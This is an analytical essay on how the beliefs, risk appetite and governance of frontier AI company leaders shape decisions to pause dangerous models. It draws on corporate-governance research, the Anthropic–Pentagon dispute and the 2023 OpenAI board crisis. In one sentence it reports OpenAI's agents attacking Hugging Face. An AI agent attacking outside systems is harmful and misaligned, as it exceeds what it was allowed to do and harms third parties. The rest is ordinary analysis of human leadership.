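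The number of companies also matters. If the leaders of five companies each faced this decision and erred independently, the chance that at least one company would go ahead would rise from 11% to 22%. The 20% figure is roughly the effect of founders on share returns and is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how widely leaders differ in judging dangerous models.

A wider spread also produces some unusually cautious leaders. A committee that always compromises might never order an expensive pause that one worried founder would order alone, so a powerful leader at a single company could make the world safer. But across the industry, cautious leaders cannot make up for reckless ones, because one company's pause does not undo another's release.

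### What a strong board changes

*Dominant CEO, Deviant Strategy, and Extreme Performance* (Tang, Crossan and Rowe, 2011), one of the studies of power that Bromiley and Rau reviewed, found that dominant chief executives tended to choose strategies far from their industry's norm. Those strategies led to either very good or very bad results. A powerful board weakened this tendency, and limited the bad results while leaving most of the chance of very good ones. Tang and colleagues suggested that a dominant chief executive with a powerful board might be the ideal combination.

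This would be good news for companies such as Anthropic, where a trust that the leader does not control elects most of the directors. But a board that pulls its leader towards the norm could make a pause less likely, because the norm at a frontier AI company may be to keep training and releasing models. Such a board would reduce the danger only if its members could recognise a dangerous model, or at least a weak argument from the leader for continuing.

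Knowledge may therefore matter as much as independence. According to *CEO Power and Firm Performance under Pressure*, directors with experience in a related industry help a company anticipate shocks, and a powerful chief executive is likely to make matters worse when the board lacks such directors. At OpenAI, the AI researchers Kolter and Christiano could fill this role, but they have no vote on the company's board.

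Some evidence contradicts the view that power makes results more extreme. Research on acquisitions has found that the stock market reacted less strongly, whether positively or negatively, to deals by powerful chief executives, apparently because they avoided more of the deals that destroy value. Founders may also be cautious because they fear losing their companies. An AI founder who saw a scandal as the greatest threat to his control might pause to avoid one. So power makes decisions depend more on the leader's own inclinations, which may be cautious.

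### How founders invest

Founders tend to invest more boldly than the people who replace them. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, studied 2,327 large listed American companies from 1992 to 2002. Founders ran 361 of them for at least part of that period. Compared with their successors at the same company, founders spent about 22% more on research and development and 38% more on buildings and equipment, relative to the average company's spending. They also made more acquisitions, but these were smaller and more often in the company's own industry.

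Comparing a founder with his successor at the same company comes close to the replacement test. But the successor always arrives later, and growing companies often cut back on investment as they mature, whoever is in charge. The results suggest that founders put more money behind their beliefs about the future, and a founder who believes in a technology may find it harder to leave expensive new computers idle. They do not show that founders are reckless. Fahlenbrach found no sign that investors reacted badly to founders' acquisitions, and research spending can include safety research.

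Founders' companies also did well for their shareholders. An investor who put equal amounts into every founder-led company from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3% a year. Adjusting for industry, the company's age, the chief executive's shareholding and other characteristics reduced that advantage to 4.4% a year. Fahlenbrach could not explain why investors had not bid up the shares of companies with such an obvious advantage. He cites an earlier study by Jayaraman and colleagues that found no overall effect among 47 founder-led companies between 1980 and 1991. He also warns that his data come from a long boom, when bold growth strategies may have worked unusually well.

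### What founders give up to stay in control

Among younger companies, founder control goes with lower value. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, surveyed 6,130 American start-ups between 2005 and 2012. He counted two levels of control, depending on whether a founder was still chief executive and whether the founders and other insiders still had a majority of the board. Each level of control went with a valuation that was 17.1% to 22.0% lower, by his calculation. (He converted his results from logarithms as if they were increases. As reductions, they come to about 15% and 18%.)

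Wasserman attributes this pattern to start-ups' need for experienced staff and investors, the best of whom demand influence in return. A founder who refuses to share control gets less money and weaker colleagues. In one of his examples, Lew Cirne gave investors three of the five board seats at his software company, Wily Technology. The board later replaced him as chief executive, and his successor sold the company for $375 million. The pattern did not appear in companies up to two years old and grew stronger with age. Wasserman compared changes within the same start-ups over time, so lasting differences in quality between start-ups cannot explain it. But a start-up that was already losing value for other reasons may have found it harder to attract investors who would have taken control.

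The leaders of frontier AI companies seem to have avoided this trade-off. Zuckerberg kept his majority of the votes, and Anthropic's founders raised many billions of dollars and then gave themselves a majority of the general vote. Investors accept such terms only when they want shares very badly, so the terms reflect the founders' strong bargaining position. They don't indicate how well the founders would handle a dangerous model.

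Wasserman also points out that outside investors often push a start-up to "swing for the fences", which raises the risk of complete failure. A founder who keeps them out may run a smaller but safer company. This supports the argument for founder control at AI companies, provided the founder is more cautious than the investors.

### How founders' votes age

Founders who keep extra votes after their company goes public appear to be worth most to shareholders in the early years. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, compared American companies with one and two classes of shares from 1980 to 2019. Dual-class companies had higher valuations when they went public, perhaps because their founders had unusual vision and skill, but the premium tended to disappear as the companies aged. In an earlier version, *The Life Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuations*,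 the premium was 13% at the end of the first year on the market and turned into a discount after about six to nine years.

The average combines two groups. According to *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (2018), companies that began with a valuation premium gradually lost it, while those that began with a discount kept it. The lasting discount suggests that investors recognised some poor controllers from the beginning.

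Cremers and colleagues suggest that the premium fades because founders sell shares but keep their votes. The gap between their share of the votes and their share of the profits widens, so their mistakes cost them less. Anthropic starts with a wide gap. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company but control just over half of the general vote. After they give away the shares they pledged, they will own about 2% and keep the same votes.

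Data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, favour dual-class companies. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, Lichtenberg reports, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These findings and those of Cremers and colleagues can both be true, because most of the decline that Cremers and colleagues describe comes after the first three years.

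Neither set of studies measures how well founders protect the public. If a founder held back a profitable model for a year, the company's valuation would probably fall, and by these studies' measures the decision would look as bad as a wasteful acquisition. The research on ageing is still relevant, because a founder's judgment can go out of date while he keeps his votes. At Meta, which went public in 2012, Zuckerberg's control has no end date.

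### Why surviving founders look better than they are

All these comparisons leave out founders who failed early or lost their jobs, so they are not a sound basis for judging founders in general. Of more than 18,000 American start-ups that first raised venture capital between 1990 and 2012, only about 0.4% had a founder who took the company public and remained chief executive with voting control for three years.

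Success also helps founders keep their jobs, which can make them look skilful even if they have no effect. Suppose 1,000 founders are no better or worse than the people who might replace them, and half of their companies succeed through luck alone. Boards keep 80% of the founders whose companies succeed and 20% of the others. Founders then run 400 successful companies and 100 unsuccessful ones, while replacements run 100 successful companies and 400 unsuccessful ones. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that founders succeed four times as often as replacements.

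Fahlenbrach knew of this problem, so in his estimates of investment and valuation he tried to isolate differences in founder status that had nothing to do with recent success. He used two facts from the distant past: whether the company bore its founder's name when it went public, and whether it dated from before 1940, in which case the founder was almost certainly dead. He could not use this method for share returns, so he argued instead that past success should already have raised the share price, making high returns less likely. This argument is reasonable but less convincing than a direct test.

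Selection can also work in the other direction. Wily's board replaced Cirne while the company was growing, because it thought the next stage needed someone with more business experience. If boards often replace founders who have done well, their successors will get some of the credit for the founders' work.

The selection of frontier AI leaders may favour boldness even more than skill. In a simple example, equal numbers of cautious and bold founders have the same average result, but the bold founders' results have twice the standard deviation. If reaching the frontier takes a result at least three of the cautious group's standard deviations above the average, 0.13% of the cautious founders and 6.7% of the bold ones will get there. The bold founders are therefore about 50 times as likely to reach the frontier. They are also about 50 times as likely to fall equally far below the average, but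 founders who failed that badly no longer run companies that people study.

A leader's record of successful gambles suggests that he is willing to gamble, but it is weak evidence that he would judge a dangerous model well. A gamble on such a model could harm many people who had no part in the decision.

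## How to judge a leader's beliefs and appetite for risk

A leader who lets a training run continue after a worrying test may think the model is probably harmless, may be more afraid of a rival than of the model, or may understand the danger and accept it. Forecasters need to know which, because better evidence of danger might stop a leader who thinks the model is harmless, while an agreement among rivals might stop one who fears falling behind. A leader who knowingly accepts the danger may not respond to either.

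### One estimate of disaster, different decisions

A pause might lower the chance of a disaster, but it might also raise the chance that a rival takes the lead. A simple rule for weighing the two is to pause if

c × (fall in the chance of disaster) × D > (rise in the chance of losing the lead) × L

D is how bad the leader thinks a disaster would be, and L is how bad he thinks losing the lead would be. The caution factor, c, is 1 for a leader who weighs a disaster strictly by its probability, and higher for one who wants an extra margin of safety.

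Suppose three leaders agree that going ahead carries a 2% chance of disaster, and that a three-month pause would cut that chance to 1% but raise the chance of losing the lead by ten percentage points. They all set D at 100.

| | Leader A | Leader B | Leader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from losing the lead (L) | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Caution factor (c) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Value of pausing | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of pausing | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
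| Decision | Pause | Go ahead | Pause |

A and B agree completely about the danger, but only A pauses. B thinks losing the lead would be six times as bad as A thinks it would be, perhaps because he expects the winner to be a careless company or a hostile government. So he may be going ahead because he fears a disaster. C agrees with B about how bad losing would be but accepts much less risk.

The rule depends on how much a pause would reduce the danger, but leaders' public estimates are usually of the total danger. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% may still refuse to pause if he thinks a pause by his company would not lower that figure. Amodei reasoned similarly in September 2026, when he wrote that the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra months. He compared research on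 those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

A single decision doesn't show which of the three quantities produced it, since A and C both pause, but for different reasons. Management researchers have the same difficulty telling an overconfident chief executive from one who simply likes risk.

### Stock options that executives keep too long

Executives often receive options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. They cannot sell the options, and their jobs already depend on the company. A cautious executive should therefore use the options fairly soon after the share price rises well above the fixed price, and invest the money elsewhere. An executive who keeps waiting may believe the company will do even better under his leadership.

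*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2005) turned this idea into three signs of overconfidence, using data on 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. An option to buy a share at $60 is 67% "in the money" when the share price is about $100.

| Sign of overconfidence | Chief executives tested | Chief executives who showed it |
|---|---|---|
| At least twice kept options that were more than 67% in the money in their fifth year | 113 | 58 (51%) |
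| Kept an option until the last year of its life, typically the tenth | 661 | 85 (13%) |
| Bought company shares on balance in more years than he sold them, over his first five years in the data | 158 | 97 (61%) |

An overconfident chief executive should think that the stock market undervalues his company, so he should dislike issuing new shares to raise money. He will therefore invest heavily when the company has cash and hold back when it does not. Malmendier and Tate found this pattern with all three signs of overconfidence. When they used the second sign to compare companies by their need for outside money, the effect was clear only in the 20% of companies that depended most on issuing shares.

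Good private information seems unlikely to explain why executives waited, since those who kept options past the 67% mark beat the S&P 500 index only 46% of the time. A taste for risk is harder to rule out. Malmendier and Tate argue that risk-tolerant executives would borrow more readily, making their investment less dependent on cash, and that ordinary risk tolerance cannot explain why some kept buying more shares. These arguments are reasonable but indirect. The three signs also agree poorly with one another, with a correlation of 0.25 between the two option measures and only 0.06 between the first of them and share purchases.

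Later evidence from interviews supports the second sign. In *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (2020), Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina used four-hour assessments of more than 2,600 candidates for management jobs, 67 of whom went on to run public companies. The chief executives who kept stock options until the last year before they expired had scored lower on listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill and calm under pressure. A leader with these weaknesses might well dismiss a safety team's warning. But only nine of the 67 had kept their options that long, and the interviewers did not rate overconfidence directly.

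The method would not work well on the leaders of frontier AI companies. Founders often keep shares to keep control. Anthropic's founders, for instance, lose their say in the founders' vote if they sell too many. A leader who judges his company's share price correctly could also still badly misjudge an AI model.

### Photographs, pronouns and pay

Chief executives, who seldom take psychological tests at all, would be unlikely to answer questions about narcissism honestly. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's all about me*, instead looked for signs that executives leave in public. They studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004, and recorded four things:

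- how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report
- how prominently he featured in the company's press releases
- how often he used words such as "I" and "my" in interviews
- how much more he earned than the next-highest-paid executive

*The Chief Egotistical Officer* (2019), an American Management Association article on an earlier version of the study, explains that the signs of narcissism came from each executive's second and third years in the job and the results from later years, so it is less likely that success produced the signs. The more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more often and bought more and larger companies. Their companies had bigger wins and bigger losses, but on average performed no better or worse than the others. Adams and colleagues found much the same pattern for powerful chief executives, and a narcissist with a lot of power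 might be even more extreme.

At least one of the four signs, how often an executive says "I", is probably worthless as a measure of narcissism. Carey, Brucks and colleagues, in *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns revisited*, tested 4,811 people in five laboratories, in English and German, with five measures of narcissism. The correlation between narcissism and saying "I" was 0.02, so narcissism would explain about 0.04% of the differences in how often people say it. Researchers who rebuilt the index for other groups of executives have often found that its signs do not rise and fall together, although they should if they all measured one trait.

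The remaining signs are clearly unreliable at AI companies. A communications department may feature the founder's face prominently because journalists want it. Zuckerberg takes a salary of one dollar, so any measure based on salary would make him look modest.

### Are founders more confident than hired executives?

Founders seem to be more optimistic than the managers boards hire. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared the two groups at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, from 2008 to 2012. Founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and in calls with investors. They also more often issued profit forecasts that turned out too high, and their use of stock options suggested they thought the market undervalued their companies.

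Cheerful language could be salesmanship, especially from someone who owns much of the company. The forecasts are stronger evidence, because the researchers could compare them with the profits that followed. Lee and colleagues treat optimism and overconfidence as the same thing, but the difference matters when deciding on a pause. Malmendier and Tate looked for executives who overrate their own skill, which is separate from being too hopeful about the economy. An AI leader may believe that AI could kill everyone and that most developers will handle it badly, yet be overconfident that his own team will handle it well.

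Counting the negative words a leader uses would not reveal overconfidence. A leader who writes long essays about bioterrorism and loss of control would look very cautious by that method, but might still overrate his ability to keep a model safe.

### What the five leaders have said

Only two of the five best-known leaders have given clear probabilities of catastrophe. In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, and in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go really badly. Musk put the chance of annihilation at about 20% in February 2025. These figures are not directly comparable, because things could go really badly without humanity being annihilated.

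Hassabis has called the risk non-zero and has declined to be more exact. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In 2023 he, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zuckerberg did not sign it. He called talk of AI doomsdays irresponsible in 2017, but wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

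*Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reports that in August Hassabis described artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) as "close at hand". For Google, a forecaster should also look at Pichai. He said in 2025 that the underlying risk was fairly high, but that he expected humanity to unite against it if it became serious enough.

Leaders' statements about losing are just as revealing. Amodei fears above all that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first, and he repeated in November 2026 that democracies must not allow it. Altman made a similar argument in 2024, describing a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta ran a greater risk by being too slow. His fear was mainly about his company's position, so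 an agreement between governments might sway him less than it would sway Amodei.

Several leaders say they would slow down if others did. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined it. This commits him to very little, because nobody expects that condition to be met soon. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down, and that Musk would never slow down anyway (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

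### Changes of mind

Amodei's views on policy have shifted consistently toward tighter limits on AI. In 2025 Anthropic mainly supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and incidents. By June 2026 Amodei was arguing, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models. In September he called for slower progress. He attributed the first change largely to his company's Mythos Preview model, which had shown how much damage AI could do to cybersecurity. The second came after AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. For a forecaster, this record suggests that demonstrations of danger change his views.

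Altman's public positions have been less consistent. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. In November 2026 he and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. He may have responded to new evidence each time, but the political mood in Washington had also changed.

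In March 2023, Musk's actions contradicted his words. He signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, about two weeks after incorporating his own AI company, xAI. In July 2025 he said that AI would probably turn out well, and that even if it did not, he would like to be alive to see it. Someone who fears a disaster but would want to be alive to see it may rate the danger as high as Amodei does and still accept far more of it.

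### Words and costly acts

In Stanford GSB's *Executive Hubris Distorts Investment Decisions*, Malmendier said that what a chief executive does with his own money is a much better guide to his confidence than what he tells the media, which could be for show. A chief executive's personal financial decisions are also a much better guide to his caution than his statements to the media.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a leader is equally likely to be cautious or bold. If 90% of cautious leaders and 60% of bold ones would give a speech about the dangers of AI, hearing the speech should raise the probability that he is cautious from 50% to only 60%. If 40% of cautious leaders and 10% of bold ones would give up a large contract for safety reasons, seeing him do so should raise it from 50% to 80%. The numbers are invented, but they show why an act can be good evidence of caution even if most cautious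 leaders wouldn't do it, as long as bold leaders are much less likely to do it.

Bold leaders will imitate a sacrifice if they benefit from it. Anthropic's call for the option to pause came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and some researchers suspected it of using alarm to promote its models. The timing makes the statement weaker evidence of its leaders' beliefs, but it does not prove insincerity, since Anthropic was nearly always raising money or releasing something. An act is more convincing if the leader had a real alternative, the loss was large for the company, and nobody could have been sure that publicity would make up for it.

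Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. These are different sacrifices in the rule above, and a leader who would readily lose a billion dollars might still refuse to fall three months behind.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026 is the best-documented case of a frontier AI leader accepting a large loss. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. It later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

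On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept. The department threatened that, if he refused, it would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was applying the label. Anthropic sued in March, and the early court results were mixed.

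The contract was small for Anthropic. Even if the full $200 million had come in a single year, it would have been 1.4% of the company's annualised revenue, then about $14 billion. The label could do much more financial damage, because defence contractors might have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. Amodei knew of the threat when he refused, so his refusal counts as a costly act.

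The refusal also brought some benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart within days, and it probably helped Anthropic recruit and keep researchers who cared about the issue. But Amodei could not have known beforehand that these gains would make up for a government blacklist. The episode is therefore strong evidence that he will risk a great deal of money and a quarrel with a powerful government over a principle he has stated in advance.

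OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. Altman said that he shared Anthropic's two limits and that the agreement respected them, so the two chief executives may have differed more in how much they trusted the government's contract language than in how much they cared about surveillance. The companies' different histories with the administration also matter.

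The dispute is much weaker evidence about a pause. Anthropic kept training models throughout, so the refusal did not require it to fall behind anyone. The question was also unusually clear, because Amodei could compare a written demand with two limits, whereas a decision to pause may depend on how to interpret nine strange results in several hundred trials.

A leader's fear of tyranny could count against a pause if he thinks pausing would let an authoritarian state get ahead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could be the ultimate tool of autocracy, and proposed that autonomous weapons be accountable to courts, legislatures and senior human overseers. Fear of tyranny also gives a leader good reason to refuse to help a government monitor its citizens.

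Anthropic's conduct that week fits this reading. On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, the company withdrew its old promise to pause. It held firm on how the state could use its models while giving itself more freedom to keep training them. In the rule's terms, the dispute suggests that Amodei gives fairly little weight to lost revenue. We can infer little from it about L, the harm he sees in losing the lead, or about how he would read ambiguous evidence of danger.

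### The people who choose to build

Anyone who runs a frontier AI company has already decided that building such systems is better than staying out. People who concluded the opposite became campaigners or academics, or left the field. According to the selection argument, forecasters should therefore expect leaders to differ little on the most important question, whether to build these systems, and expect a new leader to behave much like the old one.

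The careers of these leaders support the first part. Altman helped found OpenAI in the same year he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity. Amodei recalls struggling with whether to work in the field at all. He believes that the builders' choices largely determine the risk, which makes it possible to think AI is very dangerous and still build it. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that all will go well if everyone does their job. So leaders seem to be selected less for how dangerous they think AI is than for how much they trust themselves to make it safe.

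Views outside the companies show how wide a range of beliefs the selection of leaders may exclude. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, while Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that even one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce it. Someone with Lifland's views could hardly run Anthropic on its present strategy.

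But a leader who believes that his company should exist can still delay one model by six weeks. The selection argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent halt than against the short pauses that frontier companies have made. Some leaders have also changed their views while in office. Amodei still wants to build, but between 2023 and 2026 he came to see a use for extra time.

Boards can sometimes find a candidate who favours slowing AI down. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it made Emmett Shear interim chief executive, although he had written two months earlier that he favoured a slowdown. He was in the job for only a few days, so nobody learned whether he would have acted on that view. But his appointment shows that the pool of plausible replacements was wider than the selection argument suggests.

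### Diagnosing leaders from press reports

Readers are tempted to apply the studies of overconfidence and narcissism to people they know only from the news. In *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (Watkins, 2023), a professor at the business school IMD questioned Altman's fitness to make decisions about AI, partly because of an old magazine quotation in which Altman described his private stock of guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks in case of an engineered pandemic or a war.

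The quotation doesn't establish what the stockpile says about Altman's judgment. It might show that he takes unlikely disasters seriously, which would be a good quality in someone who has to decide about a dangerous model, or that he expects to survive a disaster that kills other people, which would be a bad one. Wealthy people in California may also have talked about such plans because their friends did.

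Watkins points out that the American military has trained psychologists screen the people who control its nuclear weapons. This is a fair argument for assessing AI leaders properly rather than from magazine profiles. Since 1973, the American Psychiatric Association has told its members not to diagnose public figures they have not examined, and forecasters have even less reason to try.

Testimony from former colleagues is more useful than a profile, but it often comes from people in a dispute. In May 2026, Musk and Altman were on opposite sides of a lawsuit. Musk's lawyers used statements by former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of the company, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

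Even a correct diagnosis of narcissism would add little to a forecast of whether a leader will pause. Chatterjee and Hambrick found that narcissistic chief executives prefer bold actions that attract attention, and a dramatic pause could be one of them. A forecaster will usually learn more from a dated list of the leader's decisions that records what he knew at the time, what he gave up with each choice and whether his colleagues wanted the same thing.

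## When boards have tried to remove or overrule a leader

A forecaster who understands a leader well can still be wrong about what the company will do, because the directors may replace that leader. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days. Most of the people involved have since testified under oath, so outsiders know more about this dispute than about any other boardroom dispute at a frontier AI company.

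### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) were co-founders who worked at the company. The other three were independent and owned no shares in the business: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

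Dismissing Altman took a majority of four votes, so the independent directors needed Sutskever's. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had waited until Altman's friends no longer clearly had a majority on the board, which happened when several directors left in quick succession.

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever used a form of disappearing email and kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

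*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day, a Friday, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples and did not mention the memo or Murati's part in it. The directors thought Altman had misled them on subjects that reportedly included safety procedures and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund. The board also removed Brockman as chair, and he left the company.

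Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic's leaders, who would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. Under the replacement test, Dario Amodei was therefore briefly a plausible replacement for Altman.

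On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men, Fortune (2023) reported. The signatories wrote that they might join the new Microsoft subsidiary, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed, although he was still on the board.

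The directors held out at first. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that they were prepared to test whether employees would quit, while venture capital investors explored legal action against the directors. Shear then threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article from that month.

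Late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. OpenAI announced that Microsoft had received a non-voting observer seat and that Altman had told staff the company had not lost a single employee.

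The board never lost its formal authority. After Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors still had three of the four votes. Altman pointed out in court that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. He had said on a podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

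### What the witnesses said in 2026

The testimony became public through a lawsuit on a different issue. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018 after failing to win control, sued in 2024, alleging that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

Toner testified that no single act had led to the dismissal and described a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, Newsday (2026) reported. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). McCauley said that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

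Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he said that Altman's conduct did not help with any grand goal, including creating safe artificial general intelligence. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart.

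Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal". He told the court that there had been misunderstandings, that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he was an honest businessman, according to Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the board had given him no warning and he could not get clear answers from directors about their reasons. He called OpenAI's handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

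Nearly all these witnesses had something to gain or lose. Altman was defending his job, and Murati and Sutskever had started AI companies of their own. Sutskever's criticism is more credible because he also held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion and risked lowering their value by attacking Altman's honesty. His evidence is weaker on details because, as he admitted, he relied on what Murati told him and did not check it with the other people involved.

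On 18 May an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits, Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted. Musk said he planned to appeal, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported. An advisory verdict technically has no standing with a higher court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), but the judge had reached the same conclusion herself. An appeal on the deadline would not decide whether Altman had misled his board.

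### Was safety the reason?

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary, the firm found that Altman's dismissal followed a loss of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the investigation, had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. But Toner, who had strong reason to defend her decision to dismiss him, also denied that a technical advance had frightened the board, Fortune (2024) reported.

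Safety therefore played only an indirect part in the dismissal. The directors were not trying to pause a model, but they believed they were not getting the information they needed to supervise safety. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that reviewed releases. When a lawyer asked Sutskever in 2025 whether the model had gone through that review, he said he did not know.

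At the trial, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side had hired, testified that if this were true, no board should accept it, even if the model later proved safe. The allegation remains unproven. A director who cannot find out whether a model had its safety review has no sound basis for overruling its release.

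### Why the board lost

Commentators have offered at least five explanations for the board's defeat. The board may have prepared badly, failed to give a convincing reason for removing Altman, or underestimated how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft. The staff may have backed Altman out of loyalty, or to protect the value of their shares. These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for the next board that tries to remove a leader.

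The testimony strongly suggests that the board prepared poorly. Sutskever said that the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced. His memo named several people the directors might want to interview, but he did not speak to them himself and could not recall discussing such interviews with the other directors. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. The WilmerHale investigators also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important partners, and had not foreseen that their actions would destabilise the company.

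The directors' worst mistake may have been to appoint Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend their decision. Toner testified that Murati's concerns had helped to persuade the directors, but that Murati was passive afterwards and did not tell her team about her part in the decision. Toner said that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise that she was the wind. Murati said in her deposition that her complaints were entirely about management and that she had not wanted the board to dismiss Altman. A director could have found this out by asking her whether she would publicly support his dismissal.

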